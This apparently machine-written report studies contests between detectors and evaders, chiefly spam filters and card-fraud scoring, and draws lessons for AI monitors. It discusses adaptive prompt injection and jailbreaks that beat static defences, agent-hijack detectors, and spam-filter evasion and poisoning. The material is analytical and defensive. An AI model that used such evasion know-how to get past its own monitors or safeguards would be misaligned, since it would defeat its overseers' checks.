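# Contests between detection and evasion: which ones defenders have won, and what they suggest for AI monitors

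## What counts as winning a contest between detection and evasion

Many automated systems sort unwanted things from acceptable ones while someone tries to get the unwanted things through. With email spam, for example, the filter is the *detector*, which reads each incoming message and either delivers it or puts it in the junk folder. The spammer is the *evader*, the party that changes its behaviour so that the detector misses it.

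Such contests have gone on for years, some for decades, around email filters, card-fraud systems, antivirus software, CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors) and ad blockers, where the evader is the publisher trying to get advertisements through. AI developers now do similar work with classifiers that block harmful requests and monitors that watch AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Whether the older contests hold any lesson for the newer ones depends first on what "winning" means, and people use the word to mean different things.

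### Why past accuracy is a poor guide

Spammers change their messages in response to the filters that catch them. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that almost all data-mining methods assume that the process producing the data is independent of what the analyst does, and that this assumption is false in spam, fraud and intrusion detection. Early spam filters weighed up the words in a message and at first did well. Spammers then added innocent words and broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation. Filter makers learned to spot those tricks, and spammers moved on to others.

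Deliberate changes to evade a spam filter differ from ordinary drift, in which the vocabulary of junk mail shifts with the season or the product. Retraining on recent mail handles drift, but it does not anticipate changes designed to get past the filter. A filter's score on last year's spam therefore measures how well it worked against spammers who had not yet encountered it.

Tests of AI defences show the same gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares defences against prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read. The strongest defences let through few attacks that used fixed templates, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of them. Part of this gap comes from the design of the test, since the fixed templates ran on 420 cases and the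 adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 vulnerable ones. The finding that adaptive attacks succeed more often is harder to dispute, and *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports the same for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Adaptive attacks defeated both of the unchanging defences in its trial.

### Two kinds of error, and the base rate

A detector's *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable items that it flags, and its *miss rate* is the share of unwanted items that it lets through. Most detectors score each item and flag those above a threshold, so the owner can lower one rate by moving the threshold, but this raises the other. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test set for AI monitors, measures these two rates.

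The *precision* is the share of flagged items that are in fact unwanted. To calculate it, the owner needs both rates and the *base rate*, which is the share of all items that are unwanted.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 items a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
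| Flagged | 9.5 | about 1,000 | about 1,010 |
| Let through | 0.5 | about 998,990 | about 998,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the day's alarms take about 84 hours to review. A better miss rate hardly helps, because a detector that caught all ten harmful items would still have a precision just under 1%. To make half of the alarms real, the owner would have to cut the false positive rate to about 1 in 100,000. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time, compared with about 99.9% for this one.

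By Bayes' theorem, precision equals *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *t* is the catch rate (one minus the miss rate) and *f* is the false positive rate. When *b* is tiny, false positives far outnumber true ones unless *f* is tiny too.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made this argument about software that searches a computer network's logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of the intrusion records at the same false positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, so he used studies of people who run power stations,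 paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false.

Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranks a randomly chosen attacked run above a randomly chosen unattacked one about 88% of the time. If attackers hijack 2% of runs and the owner sets the threshold to catch 80% of those, the detector raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts are true. Published test scores tend to hide this problem. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that benchmarks contain a far larger share of misuse than any real deployment does.

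A second check on the flagged items can remove most false alarms if the second detector's mistakes are independent of the first's. Harm is less rare among those items, so if both detectors had the same error rates, the service in the example would end the day with about nine true alarms and one false one. But the harmless items that one detector flags often resemble harmful ones, so the second may well flag them too. Three of the detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* flagged harmless lookalikes more often than ordinary harmless runs.

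Some people also cause false positives on purpose. Schneier's *The Commercial Speech Arms Race* (2009) describes how Google began banning advertisers who clicked on their own ads for money. Others then built bots to click on their competitors' ads and get those competitors banned.

### When a try pays

Evaders also have costs. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a success is worth *V* to the evader, and each attempt costs *C*, then an attempt is worth making when *p* × *V* > *C*.

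Suppose one scam message in 10,000 brings in $500 and each message costs one cent to send. The expected return is five cents per message, so the scam is profitable. A filter that stops three messages in four cuts the return to 1.25 cents, which still exceeds the cost. A filter that stops nine in ten cuts it to half a cent, and the scammer loses money on average. The scam therefore survives a miss rate of 25% but not one of 10%. The threshold between them depends on *V* and *C*, which the filter's owner may know very little about.

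In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014) bases his account of online crime on this inequality. He argues that the cost must include everything the criminal does, from finding a suitable victim to turning access into money. Stealing a bank password may be easy, but emptying the account is harder because banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so the thief needs an accomplice who will pass the money on in a form that nobody can recover.

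Evaders have a base-rate problem too. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley calculates that if only 1% of people are worth attacking and the attacker cannot tell which, attacking everyone is profitable only if the net gain from a good target exceeds 99 times the cost of an attack. He argues that the implausible story in the scam email helps by driving away everyone except the most gullible, which saves the scammer from corresponding with the rest.

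Dalvi and colleagues apply similar reasoning to disguise. Their evader looks for the change that gets an item past the detector with the least loss, and makes it only if that loss is smaller than the gain from getting through. A spammer loses nothing by misspelling a word, but rewriting the message until it no longer sells the product would defeat the purpose.

The inequality no longer limits attacks when attempts are almost free or when success is worth almost anything to the attacker. Herley doubts that attacks are ever completely free, because free attacks would hit every target all the time, and that doesn't happen. He also restricts his argument to crime committed for money. An evader who wants revenge or the admiration of friends still weighs effort against reward in some way, but those rewards have no market price.

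### Pace

A detector's error rates stay accurate only until evaders adapt. *AI Cyber League*, a post by AI Village, a community of AI security practitioners, proposes two measures of how the contest is going. *Time-to-bypass* is how long evaders can expect to take to find a method that works reliably. *Time-to-respond* is how long the defender then takes to block that method.

How long a detector remains open to evasion depends on both how quickly evaders find a bypass and how quickly the defender closes it. If evaders need *B* days to find a bypass, the defender needs *R* days to close it, and the search then starts again, the detector can be bypassed for roughly *R* / (*B* + *R*) of the time. That is about 3% if finding a bypass takes 30 days and closing it takes one, but 60% if finding it takes two days and closing it takes three, however well the detector scored at release.

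Time-to-respond starts when the bypass occurs, not when somebody notices it. Noticing is the hard part, according to AI Village, and mature teams spend most of their time on it. The first response can be crude, such as a simple blocklist, with proper retraining to follow.

Facebook's engineers built a system around this idea. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System* (2011), divide the contest into four phases. The evader attacks unnoticed; the defender notices and prepares a response; the response works; the evader realises this and looks for a way round it. The defender tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the others. One way to lengthen them is to hide the response from the evader. For example, someone using a suspected phishing account to steal passwords can still see the messages they send, but nobody else can.

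Speed can matter more than accuracy in this setting. Stein and colleagues would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack touches 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it touches 100,000. They show one phishing campaign that went undetected until its eighth hour, after the attackers had used their first few accounts to capture others. The preference makes sense for attacks that spread from user to user and for harm that the company can largely undo by giving accounts back. It makes less sense when the first successful attack does all the damage.

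### Three outcomes that people call winning

Some people take winning to mean that evasion has become impossible. This is the textbook standard in computer security, where a system has to withstand every attack, including unknown ones. To meet it, a detector would need a miss rate of zero, even against methods that do not exist yet. AI Village likens a secure model to one that is right 100% of the time, and says that neither will ever exist.

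Herley objects to the standard of complete protection itself, so his objection would apply even if someone could occasionally meet it. If only complete protection counts, almost every security measure is worthless, since none provides it alone, and there is no basis for preferring one to another. Yet most people ignore most security advice and are not regularly harmed. A defender can also easily make evasion impossible by blocking everything. As McKenzie points out in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2022), a merchant who never trusted anyone would suffer no fraud but would have no customers.

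A weaker claim is that evasion is *no longer profitable*. Evaders could still get through, but they give up because their expected gain, *p* × *V*, has fallen below their cost, *C*. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains much of everyday safety this way. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally let an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

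To apply this test generally, a defender would have to know how much effort an attempt takes and what it gains for every kind of evader, including the most skilled, who need the least effort. The defender would also have to keep checking as tools improve. A fall in attempts is some evidence that the defender has won, but a fall in *detected* attempts may only mean that evaders have got better at avoiding detection.

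In the remaining sense, defenders win when *losses stay small and stable at a tolerable false positive rate*. Some evasion still succeeds, but the harm remains a small share of what passes through the system and does not grow over repeated rounds of adaptation, and legitimate users tolerate the detector's mistakes. The rest of this report uses this standard because defenders can measure it without seeing the evader's financial records. It also counts both missed evasion and false positives, so defenders cannot meet it by blocking everything or nothing.

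It is also roughly the standard businesses already use. McKenzie compares fraud to rent or advertising, an expense that a sensible manager keeps in proportion. A seller of video games, whose margins often exceed 90%, can approve orders that a seller of phones would hold for a telephone call.

Whether losses count as small under this standard depends on whose losses are measured. Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, reports changes in fraud losses between 2021 and 2023 on in-person debit card payments in the United States over the large networks, such as Visa and Mastercard. Losses fell by 1.0 basis point (one hundredth of one percent of the value paid) for merchants and by 0.2 for card issuers, but rose by 0.8 for cardholders. A merchant and a cardholder could therefore disagree about who was winning. The cost of the defence should count too, since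 losses that stay level only because the defender doubles its spending every year are not stable in any useful sense. And where a single successful evasion would be a disaster, even a small and steady rate of loss is unacceptable.

### Displacement

A defender can also appear to meet the standard by failing to count *displacement*, which is when evaders move to another target or method after the defender blocks the first.

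Suppose swindlers on an online marketplace contact buyers through the site's messages and pull off 1,000 scams a month at an average of $100, so buyers lose $100,000. The site installs a detector, and message scams drop to 100 a month. The security team reports a 90% fall in losses, to $10,000. Meanwhile, the swindlers have started posting fake listings, which nobody screens, and these bring in 700 scams a month at $130 each. Buyers now lose $91,000 through listings and $10,000 through messages, slightly more in total than before. If the swindlers had managed only 200 listing scams, total losses would have fallen to $36,000, and the detector would have been a real success, though a smaller one than the team reported. The message figures are the same in both cases, so the team can't tell from them whether total losses fell.

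Chip cards are hard to counterfeit, but nobody checks the chip on remote purchases. According to Hayashi's 2025 briefing for the Kansas City Fed, fraud on those purchases rose markedly in many countries after banks introduced the cards. It did not jump in the United States immediately after the change there in 2015, perhaps because criminals could still use the magnetic stripe and so had less reason to switch to remote fraud.

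Crime prevention does not always displace crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects. The reviewers found displacement in 26% of 572 checks. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the place or type of offence that the project had targeted. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the projects on average prevented more crime than they moved to nearby places.

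Most of that evidence comes from streets, shops and housing estates, where an offender who moves has to learn a new neighbourhood or a new trade. An online swindler can switch from scam messages to fake listings in an afternoon, so the figures probably overstate how well online defenders do. The Center adds that some displacement does not appear in the data, because offenders may switch to crimes that victims seldom report or move to places where the researchers have no records.

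## Identity and reputation, and how email filters contained spam

An evader who can replace a blocked account for free loses nothing when a detector catches it. Detection hurts more when the evader needs an account, address or card that takes money or time to replace. Email has a long record of what happens as defenders make such identities harder to replace.

How much a block costs an evader depends on the price of the identity and how much the evader has used it before the block. Suppose a spammer pays $1 for an internet domain to send from. If the domain delivers 100,000 messages before filters block it, it adds a thousandth of a cent to the cost of each message. If it delivers only 100, it adds a cent to each, and by the break-even rule a campaign earning half a cent per message loses money. Defenders can therefore raise an evader's cost per message by blocking identities sooner, even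 if the price of an identity stays the same.

An identity can be hard to replace without carrying a legal name. A domain that has sent wanted mail for ten years is one example, even if nobody knows who owns it. A legal name, by contrast, can be easy to get. *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study of the spam business by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, looked at firms that arrange card-payment accounts for dubious merchants. One of them advertised "ready-made shell companies already incorporated, immediately available". Asking such a merchant for company papers would have achieved very little.

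### Keyword rules and blocklists

Early filters looked for words their makers had noticed in spam. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules of this kind. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he reports that searching for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages.

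Mail servers that use blocklists refuse mail from the IP addresses of computers that have sent spam, regardless of what the message contains. Spammers responded by sending through botnets, networks of other people's computers that criminals have infected. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues observed one botnet in 2008 and found that 81% of the machines that reported sending spam appeared on a major blocklist. For machines that were listed after they started sending, the median delay was an hour and a half.

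That response was fast, and fewer messages got through afterwards at most of the domains the botnet targeted. But the addresses were very cheap to replace. Levchenko and colleagues put the price of infected computers at about $200 per thousand in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia, so a new address cost between half a cent and 20 cents.

### Bayesian filters

Graham gave up on writing rules and counted words instead. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and worked out, for each word, how strongly its presence suggested spam. If a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate ones, its spam probability is

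*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*)

The factor of 2 makes the filter less likely to mark a message as spam, because Graham thought that losing a real message was about ten times worse than receiving spam. He also capped each of the two ratios at 1, kept *p* between 0.01 and 0.99, and ignored words that occurred too few times.

For a new message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

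*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ / [*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)]

It flags the message if *P* is above 0.9. The formula treats the words as independent pieces of evidence, which they are not, but it worked well.

Consider a very short message with only three telling words, and invented counts from 4,000 messages of each kind.

| Word | Occurrences in spam | Occurrences in legitimate mail | Spam probability |
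|---|---|---|---|
| mortgage | 360 | 20 | 0.9 |
| offer | 320 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 90 | 0.1 |

With only "mortgage" and "offer", *P* is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.97, and the message goes to the junk folder. Adding "Tuesday" lowers *P* to 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018), or 0.8, and the filter delivers the message.

Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages in his own mail and flagged no legitimate ones. In *Plan for Spam FAQ*, he admitted that his mail might be unusually easy to sort. He wrote a lot about programming, so a message that mentioned the programming language Lisp was very likely to get through. But he wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail, partly so that spammers would have no single filter to tune their messages against.

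Graham also expected the filters to keep up with spammers. If spammers misspelled a word, the misspelling would soon become better evidence of spam than the original, since nobody else used it. He predicted that filters would force spammers to cut their sales pitch to a bland sentence and a link, which would draw too few responses to keep them in business.

### Good words and poisoned training data

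In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well padding spam with innocent words, as in the "Tuesday" example, could work. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, a relative of Graham's, and the other used maximum entropy, a more accurate method. They set both to a false positive rate of 10%, which was high partly because users had mislabelled some of the mail.

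Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Words that were common in news reports or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better for evading filters. With the best list of such words, a spammer who had no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter by adding 112 words, or past a maximum entropy filter by adding 149.

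A spammer who could send test messages needed far fewer words. The spammer starts with one message that the filter delivers and one that it blocks, then changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it, which produces a message that only just counts as spam. The spammer then tests dictionary words by adding each one separately to this message, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word. After about 62,000 tests, 29 good words were enough to fool naive Bayes. After about 69,000, nine were enough to fool maximum entropy, which was the more accurate filter but the easier one to fool.

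Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. The attacks made the two filters block between 63% and 99.9% less spam. After being retrained on padded messages, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. The test covered only one round, though, and the simulated spammer did not search for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain faster than spammers can search.

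Real spammers kept changing their methods. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised its letters with a particular web code. Filter makers learned to spot the code, and by 2004 the trick had vanished. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with invisible tags, which are harder to detect, rose from 7% to 15%.

Retraining also lets attackers damage the filter. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter, by sending it messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The user correctly marks these messages as spam, so the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and starts to filter out legitimate mail. When such messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter became useless to most people, who would have to turn it off. But the attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the mail, they contained more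 than six times as many words as all the other messages combined.

A narrower version of the attack aimed to hide one expected message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. If the attacker could guess 30% of the words in it, 300 poisoned messages in a mailbox of 5,000 changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that measures how much each new message would harm the filter's accuracy before training on it. The defence caught every bulk poisoning message without flagging any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the trial, but it could not detect the narrower attack, because the damage shows up only when the target message arrives.

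### Proving which domain sent a message

Spammers can easily change their wording, so large email providers came to rely more on who was sending. They first had to know which domain a message really came from. Email originally had no way to check this, and anyone could type any address into the "From" line.

Three standards fill the gap. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key the domain's owner has published. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) ties these checks to the address the reader sees. It also lets the owner tell receivers whether to take no action on mail that fails, put it in the junk folder, or reject it.

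Authentication does not show that anybody wants the message. A spammer can register a new domain and pass every check. When Microsoft and others introduced an early scheme called SenderID, spammers adopted it faster than legitimate senders did. Authentication does prevent senders from borrowing someone else's reputation. A fraudster can no longer send mail from a bank's exact domain if the bank tells receivers to reject forgeries and they comply, although a lookalike domain may still fool customers.

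Domain owners were slow to adopt SPF and DMARC. Earlier surveys reviewed in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records at roughly 45% to 54% of the million most popular sites. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) reports that only about 5% of 280 million active domains had a DMARC record. Adoption was much faster when it was required. According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a 2017 order to US federal agencies raised their use of DMARC from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months.

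### Reputation and the 2024 rules

Once a provider knows which domain sent a message, it can record how people treated that domain's earlier mail. According to *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022), Gmail's filters use the sender's IP address and domain, whether a bulk sender has authenticated its mail, and users' actions, such as marking a message as spam. A provider with many users has an advantage because reports from the first recipients of a spam campaign can protect the rest.

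Reputation makes a new domain hard to use for spam, even if it sells for a dollar. The domain has no record, and the only way to earn a good one is to send mail that people want, which takes time and is no use to most spammers. They can instead take over a company's account, whose mail passes authentication and benefits from the company's good record until somebody notices the hijacking.

In 2022 Google began to require some form of authentication on mail to Gmail addresses. The number of unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received then fell by 75%, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). The same post announced stricter rules from February 2024 for anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail. These senders must authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep spam complaints below a limit. Google withholds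 help with delivery problems from bulk senders whose complaint rate exceeds 0.3%, which is more than 15 complaints a day for a sender of 5,000 daily messages.

Google later reported a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells authentication services. The drop shows that senders complied or that Gmail turned them away. It does not measure spam, because a legitimate newsletter that starts signing its mail also reduces the count.

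Users' complaints are a more direct measure of harm. Wen (2024) writes in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google had also introduced new AI filters that year, so the bulk-sender rules may explain only part of the drop.

Domain owners could comply with the rules by publishing a DMARC record that requested no action against forgeries, and many did no more than that. The Internet Society found that the rules clearly increased the number of DMARC records, but that only 46.9% of the domains with one had a policy of junking or rejecting all failing mail. Since November 2025, Gmail has delayed or rejected more of the mail that breaks the rules, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

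### What spam earned, and who handled the money

Kanich and colleagues found how low a response rate can sustain a spammer. They added their own machines to the Storm botnet to relay its operators' instructions to infected computers, and changed the links in some of the spam to lead to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days in 2008, the botnet sent nearly 350 million of these altered messages for an online pharmacy. They led to 28 attempted purchases, or about one for every 12 million messages.

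The orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million messages. Spammers who worked on commission typically kept about half, or around $4 per million. Hiring someone to send spam cost nearly $80 per million at the time, so a hired campaign would have been profitable only if sending had been 20 times cheaper. Kanich and colleagues inferred that the botnet's operators were probably advertising for themselves and paying little beyond the wages of a few programmers.

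The researchers had altered only about 1.5% of the botnet's spam, so they scaled up their results to estimate its total pharmacy sales at $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. They warned against applying these figures to other campaigns, and 28 orders from one botnet are a small sample. Still, the margins look thin enough for a modest increase in costs to matter.

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the place where defenders could impose such a cost. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months of 2010, identified sites selling drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and placed more than 100 orders. They could identify the bank that took the payment for 76 orders, and found only 13 banks. Three of them handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by the volume of spam advertising them.

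The banks were a good target because they were hard to replace as well as few in number. A single registrar had sold almost 40% of the domains, but a spammer could switch to another and buy new domains for under a dollar each. A new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept such business. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, they found only one bank they had not seen before.

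Brand owners and card networks soon tested the idea. An investigator would buy counterfeit goods, trace the merchant account, and complain to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years during these efforts. A merchant who lost an account could also lose hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months. The campaign devastated the trade in counterfeit software. Efforts against online pharmacies were less careful and did less damage, although some programmes closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

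The sellers adapted here too. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that screened out investigators' test purchases with the same kind of anti-fraud software that honest shops use. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) had warned that closing three banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. The method also works only on spam that sells something by card, so it doesn't stop phishing for passwords, which requires no merchant account.

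### What Gmail's 99.9% counts

Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. It published this figure, which is its own measurement, in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and repeats it in *Email that keeps your private information safe*, without explaining the calculation. To calculate a miss rate, Google has to count the messages its filters missed, but it can learn of those only from users' reports or later detection, so the count leaves out scams that nobody recognises.

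Even if the claim is true, a lot of unwanted mail still gets through. According to Kumaran's 2023 post, Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If that is 99.9% of the total, about 15 million a day get through, or roughly two a year for each of the 2.5 billion users that Wen mentions. That would be a very good result for ordinary junk mail.

But the percentage counts harmless junk and dangerous fraud alike. Suppose spammers send 10,000 messages and the filter blocks all but ten convincing scams, or 99.9%. If other spammers then send 90,000 crude advertisements and the filter blocks them all, the figure rises to 99.99%, even though the same ten scams got through. The claim also omits the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate mail the filter blocks.

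The claim that Google's filter stops 99.9% of spam is also hard to reconcile with some of the company's other figures. Wen writes that a new language model trained on phishing, malware and spam blocks 20% more spam than before. A filter that was already so effective could not improve by that much on the same mail, so the 20% must refer to a narrower comparison or to a larger volume of spam. Wen also lists fake invoices, false celebrity endorsements and extortion threats containing the victim's home address as scams "in heavy use" that season.

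Targeted phishing is the hardest case for filters of this kind. In an experiment at Indiana University in the mid-2000s, 16% of people gave up their credentials to a phishing message from a stranger, and 72% did when it seemed to come from a friend. An attacker who succeeds this often needs very few messages, so hardly anyone receives one and can report it. The price of new domains deters spammers who need a great many of them, but the price of one is trivial compared with the money in a company's bank account.

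Language models make this kind of attack cheaper because they can write a fluent, personal message to each of a thousand people for almost nothing. Clumsy wording and repeated text then become weaker clues. But a language model does not provide a domain with a good record, so filters that rely on reputation should suffer less than filters that rely on words. Google does not break down its 99.9% figure for targeted phishing or AI-written mail, so readers can't tell from it how well Gmail handled either in 2025 and 2026.

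### Does better filtering create more spam?

*Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* argues that good filters increase the total volume of spam, rather than putting spammers out of business as Graham expected. Spammers compete for the limited attention of people reading their email. A filter removes most of the competition, so any message that gets through reaches a less cluttered inbox and is more likely to earn money, which attracts more spammers. The article compares spammers to fishing boats that each take what they can from a common stock.

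Whether this happens depends on how much more a spam message earns when it has fewer competitors in the inbox. If a filter blocks 90% of spam, each message is a tenth as likely to arrive as before, so a delivered message must become more than ten times as valuable for spamming to pay better. That is conceivable in an inbox with hundreds of advertisements for the same pills. It is much less likely once the inbox is nearly clean, because removing the last few competing messages frees hardly any of the reader's attention.

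Spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% within a decade, even as filters improved. But the internet was also growing and botnets were making messages cheaper to send, so the trend alone can't establish whether better filters led spammers to send more. Most of the extra spam never reached anyone, but email providers had to pay to receive and sort it, which favours companies large enough to spread the cost over many users.

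Concentration makes filters better, because a large provider sees more of each spam campaign, but it leaves small senders dependent on a few companies' rules. Mailgun, which sells email delivery, found in a survey that 36.9% of senders did not know about the 2024 requirements. Many of those who send little mail had little to change, but they have trouble establishing a reputation. A small club that runs its own mail server sends too few messages to build much of a record, and its new domain is hard for a filter to distinguish from a spammer's. If its messages go to the junk folder, the club may never find out that this happened, or why. It can avoid the problem by paying an established mailing company to send its messages, but this concentrates email a little further.

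## Reliable labels and liability, and how card fraud was kept small

Banks that issue payment cards learn more about their detectors' mistakes than email providers do, because customers read their statements and want stolen money back. Customers' complaints give the banks reliable *labels*, which are after-the-fact judgments of whether a payment was fraudulent.

Labels are most useful when they arrive soon and are mostly right. An issuer that hears of a fraud within days can adjust its detector before thieves have used the same method many times, but wrong labels train the detector to make mistakes. Losses from missed fraud give a company a reason to improve its defences only if it bears them, and that reason helps only if the company can do something about the fraud. Payment cards have come fairly close to having both reliable labels and losses that fall on companies able to reduce them,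 though this took changes to the rules.

### One payment, from purchase to label

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to order £200 headphones online. The shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the issuer, which has to answer almost at once. The issuer's software turns the request into *features*, measurable facts such as the amount, the country, the type of shop and the time since the card's last payment. Many features compare the payment with the cardholder's habits, since £200 is ordinary for some people and unusual for others. Two tiny purchases in the previous ten minutes would look suspicious, because thieves often test a stolen number before using it.

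A model combines the features into a risk score. The issuer can convert this score into a probability by checking what share of past payments with the same score turned out to be fraudulent. It then approves the payment, declines it, or challenges the buyer, for instance by asking for confirmation in the bank's app.

If the issuer approves the headphone purchase, the real cardholder eventually notices the charge and disputes it. The issuer refunds the cardholder and, where the network's rules make the shop responsible, takes the money back from the shop's bank in a *chargeback*. The payment goes into the training data as fraud, while payments that nobody disputes within a few months go in as genuine.

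Some of these labels are wrong, because cardholders sometimes dispute purchases they made, either dishonestly or because they don't recognise the shop's name. According to the website ExpertSure, Mastercard estimated that such disputes made up 45% of chargebacks in 2024. That figure is second-hand, but even a much lower share would cause errors in a model that treated every dispute as theft. Declined payments never lead to a dispute, so unless the customer calls to complain, the issuer can't tell whether it stopped a thief or an honest buyer.

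In the early 1990s, banks began scoring payments with neural networks, programs that learn from examples how to weigh and combine features. The software company HNC launched its Falcon system in 1992. Ghosh and Reilly, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network* (1994), trained a network on labelled transactions from a card issuer and tested it on the following two months of account activity. It detected about ten times as many defrauded accounts as the existing hand-written rules, with a twentieth of the false positives. Thieves had not yet had a chance to adapt to the network, so the test probably overstated how well it would work in use. But banks could retrain their networks as new disputes arrived.

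### What each mistake costs

If a payment has a probability *p* of being fraudulent, approving it costs the issuer *p* × *L* on average, where *L* is the loss from a fraud. Declining it costs (1 − *p*) × *D*, where *D* is the cost of turning away a genuine customer. The issuer should therefore prefer declining to approving when

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

Suppose that wrongly declining a sale costs the issuer £10, mostly because the customer may switch to another bank's card. The threshold is then 10/210, or 4.8%, for the £200 headphones and 10/30, or 33%, for a £20 book, so the issuer should accept a much higher risk of fraud on the book.

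A challenge makes the choice easier. Suppose it costs £1 per genuine buyer in annoyance and abandoned purchases, and it stops nine thieves in ten. The average costs for a £200 payment are then:

| Probability of fraud | Approve | Challenge | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £0.20 | £1.02 | £9.99 |
| 3% | £6.00 | £1.57 | £9.70 |
| 40% | £80.00 | £8.60 | £6.00 |

With these numbers, the issuer should challenge any payment whose probability of fraud is between about 0.55% and 31%. At the lower end, it challenges 180 genuine buyers for every thief. This is workable because the customer does the checking in a few seconds, but it would be hopeless if staff had to investigate each alarm. Issuers need such a quick check because fraud is so rare. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, about 17 million of the 111 billion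 payments made in 2024 with cards from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) were fraudulent, or one in 6,500.

The formula also shows why liability matters. If the shop has to cover the fraud, *L* is close to zero for the issuer, so the threshold rises to nearly 100% and the issuer has almost no financial reason to decline any transaction.

### Chip cards and who pays for a forgery

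A magnetic stripe gives the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working card. A chip uses a secret key stored inside it to produce a new code for each payment, so a copy of an old code is useless. But the chip protects a payment only if the shop has a terminal that can read it. Issuers used to bear most of the losses from counterfeit cards, while shops decided whether to buy new terminals.

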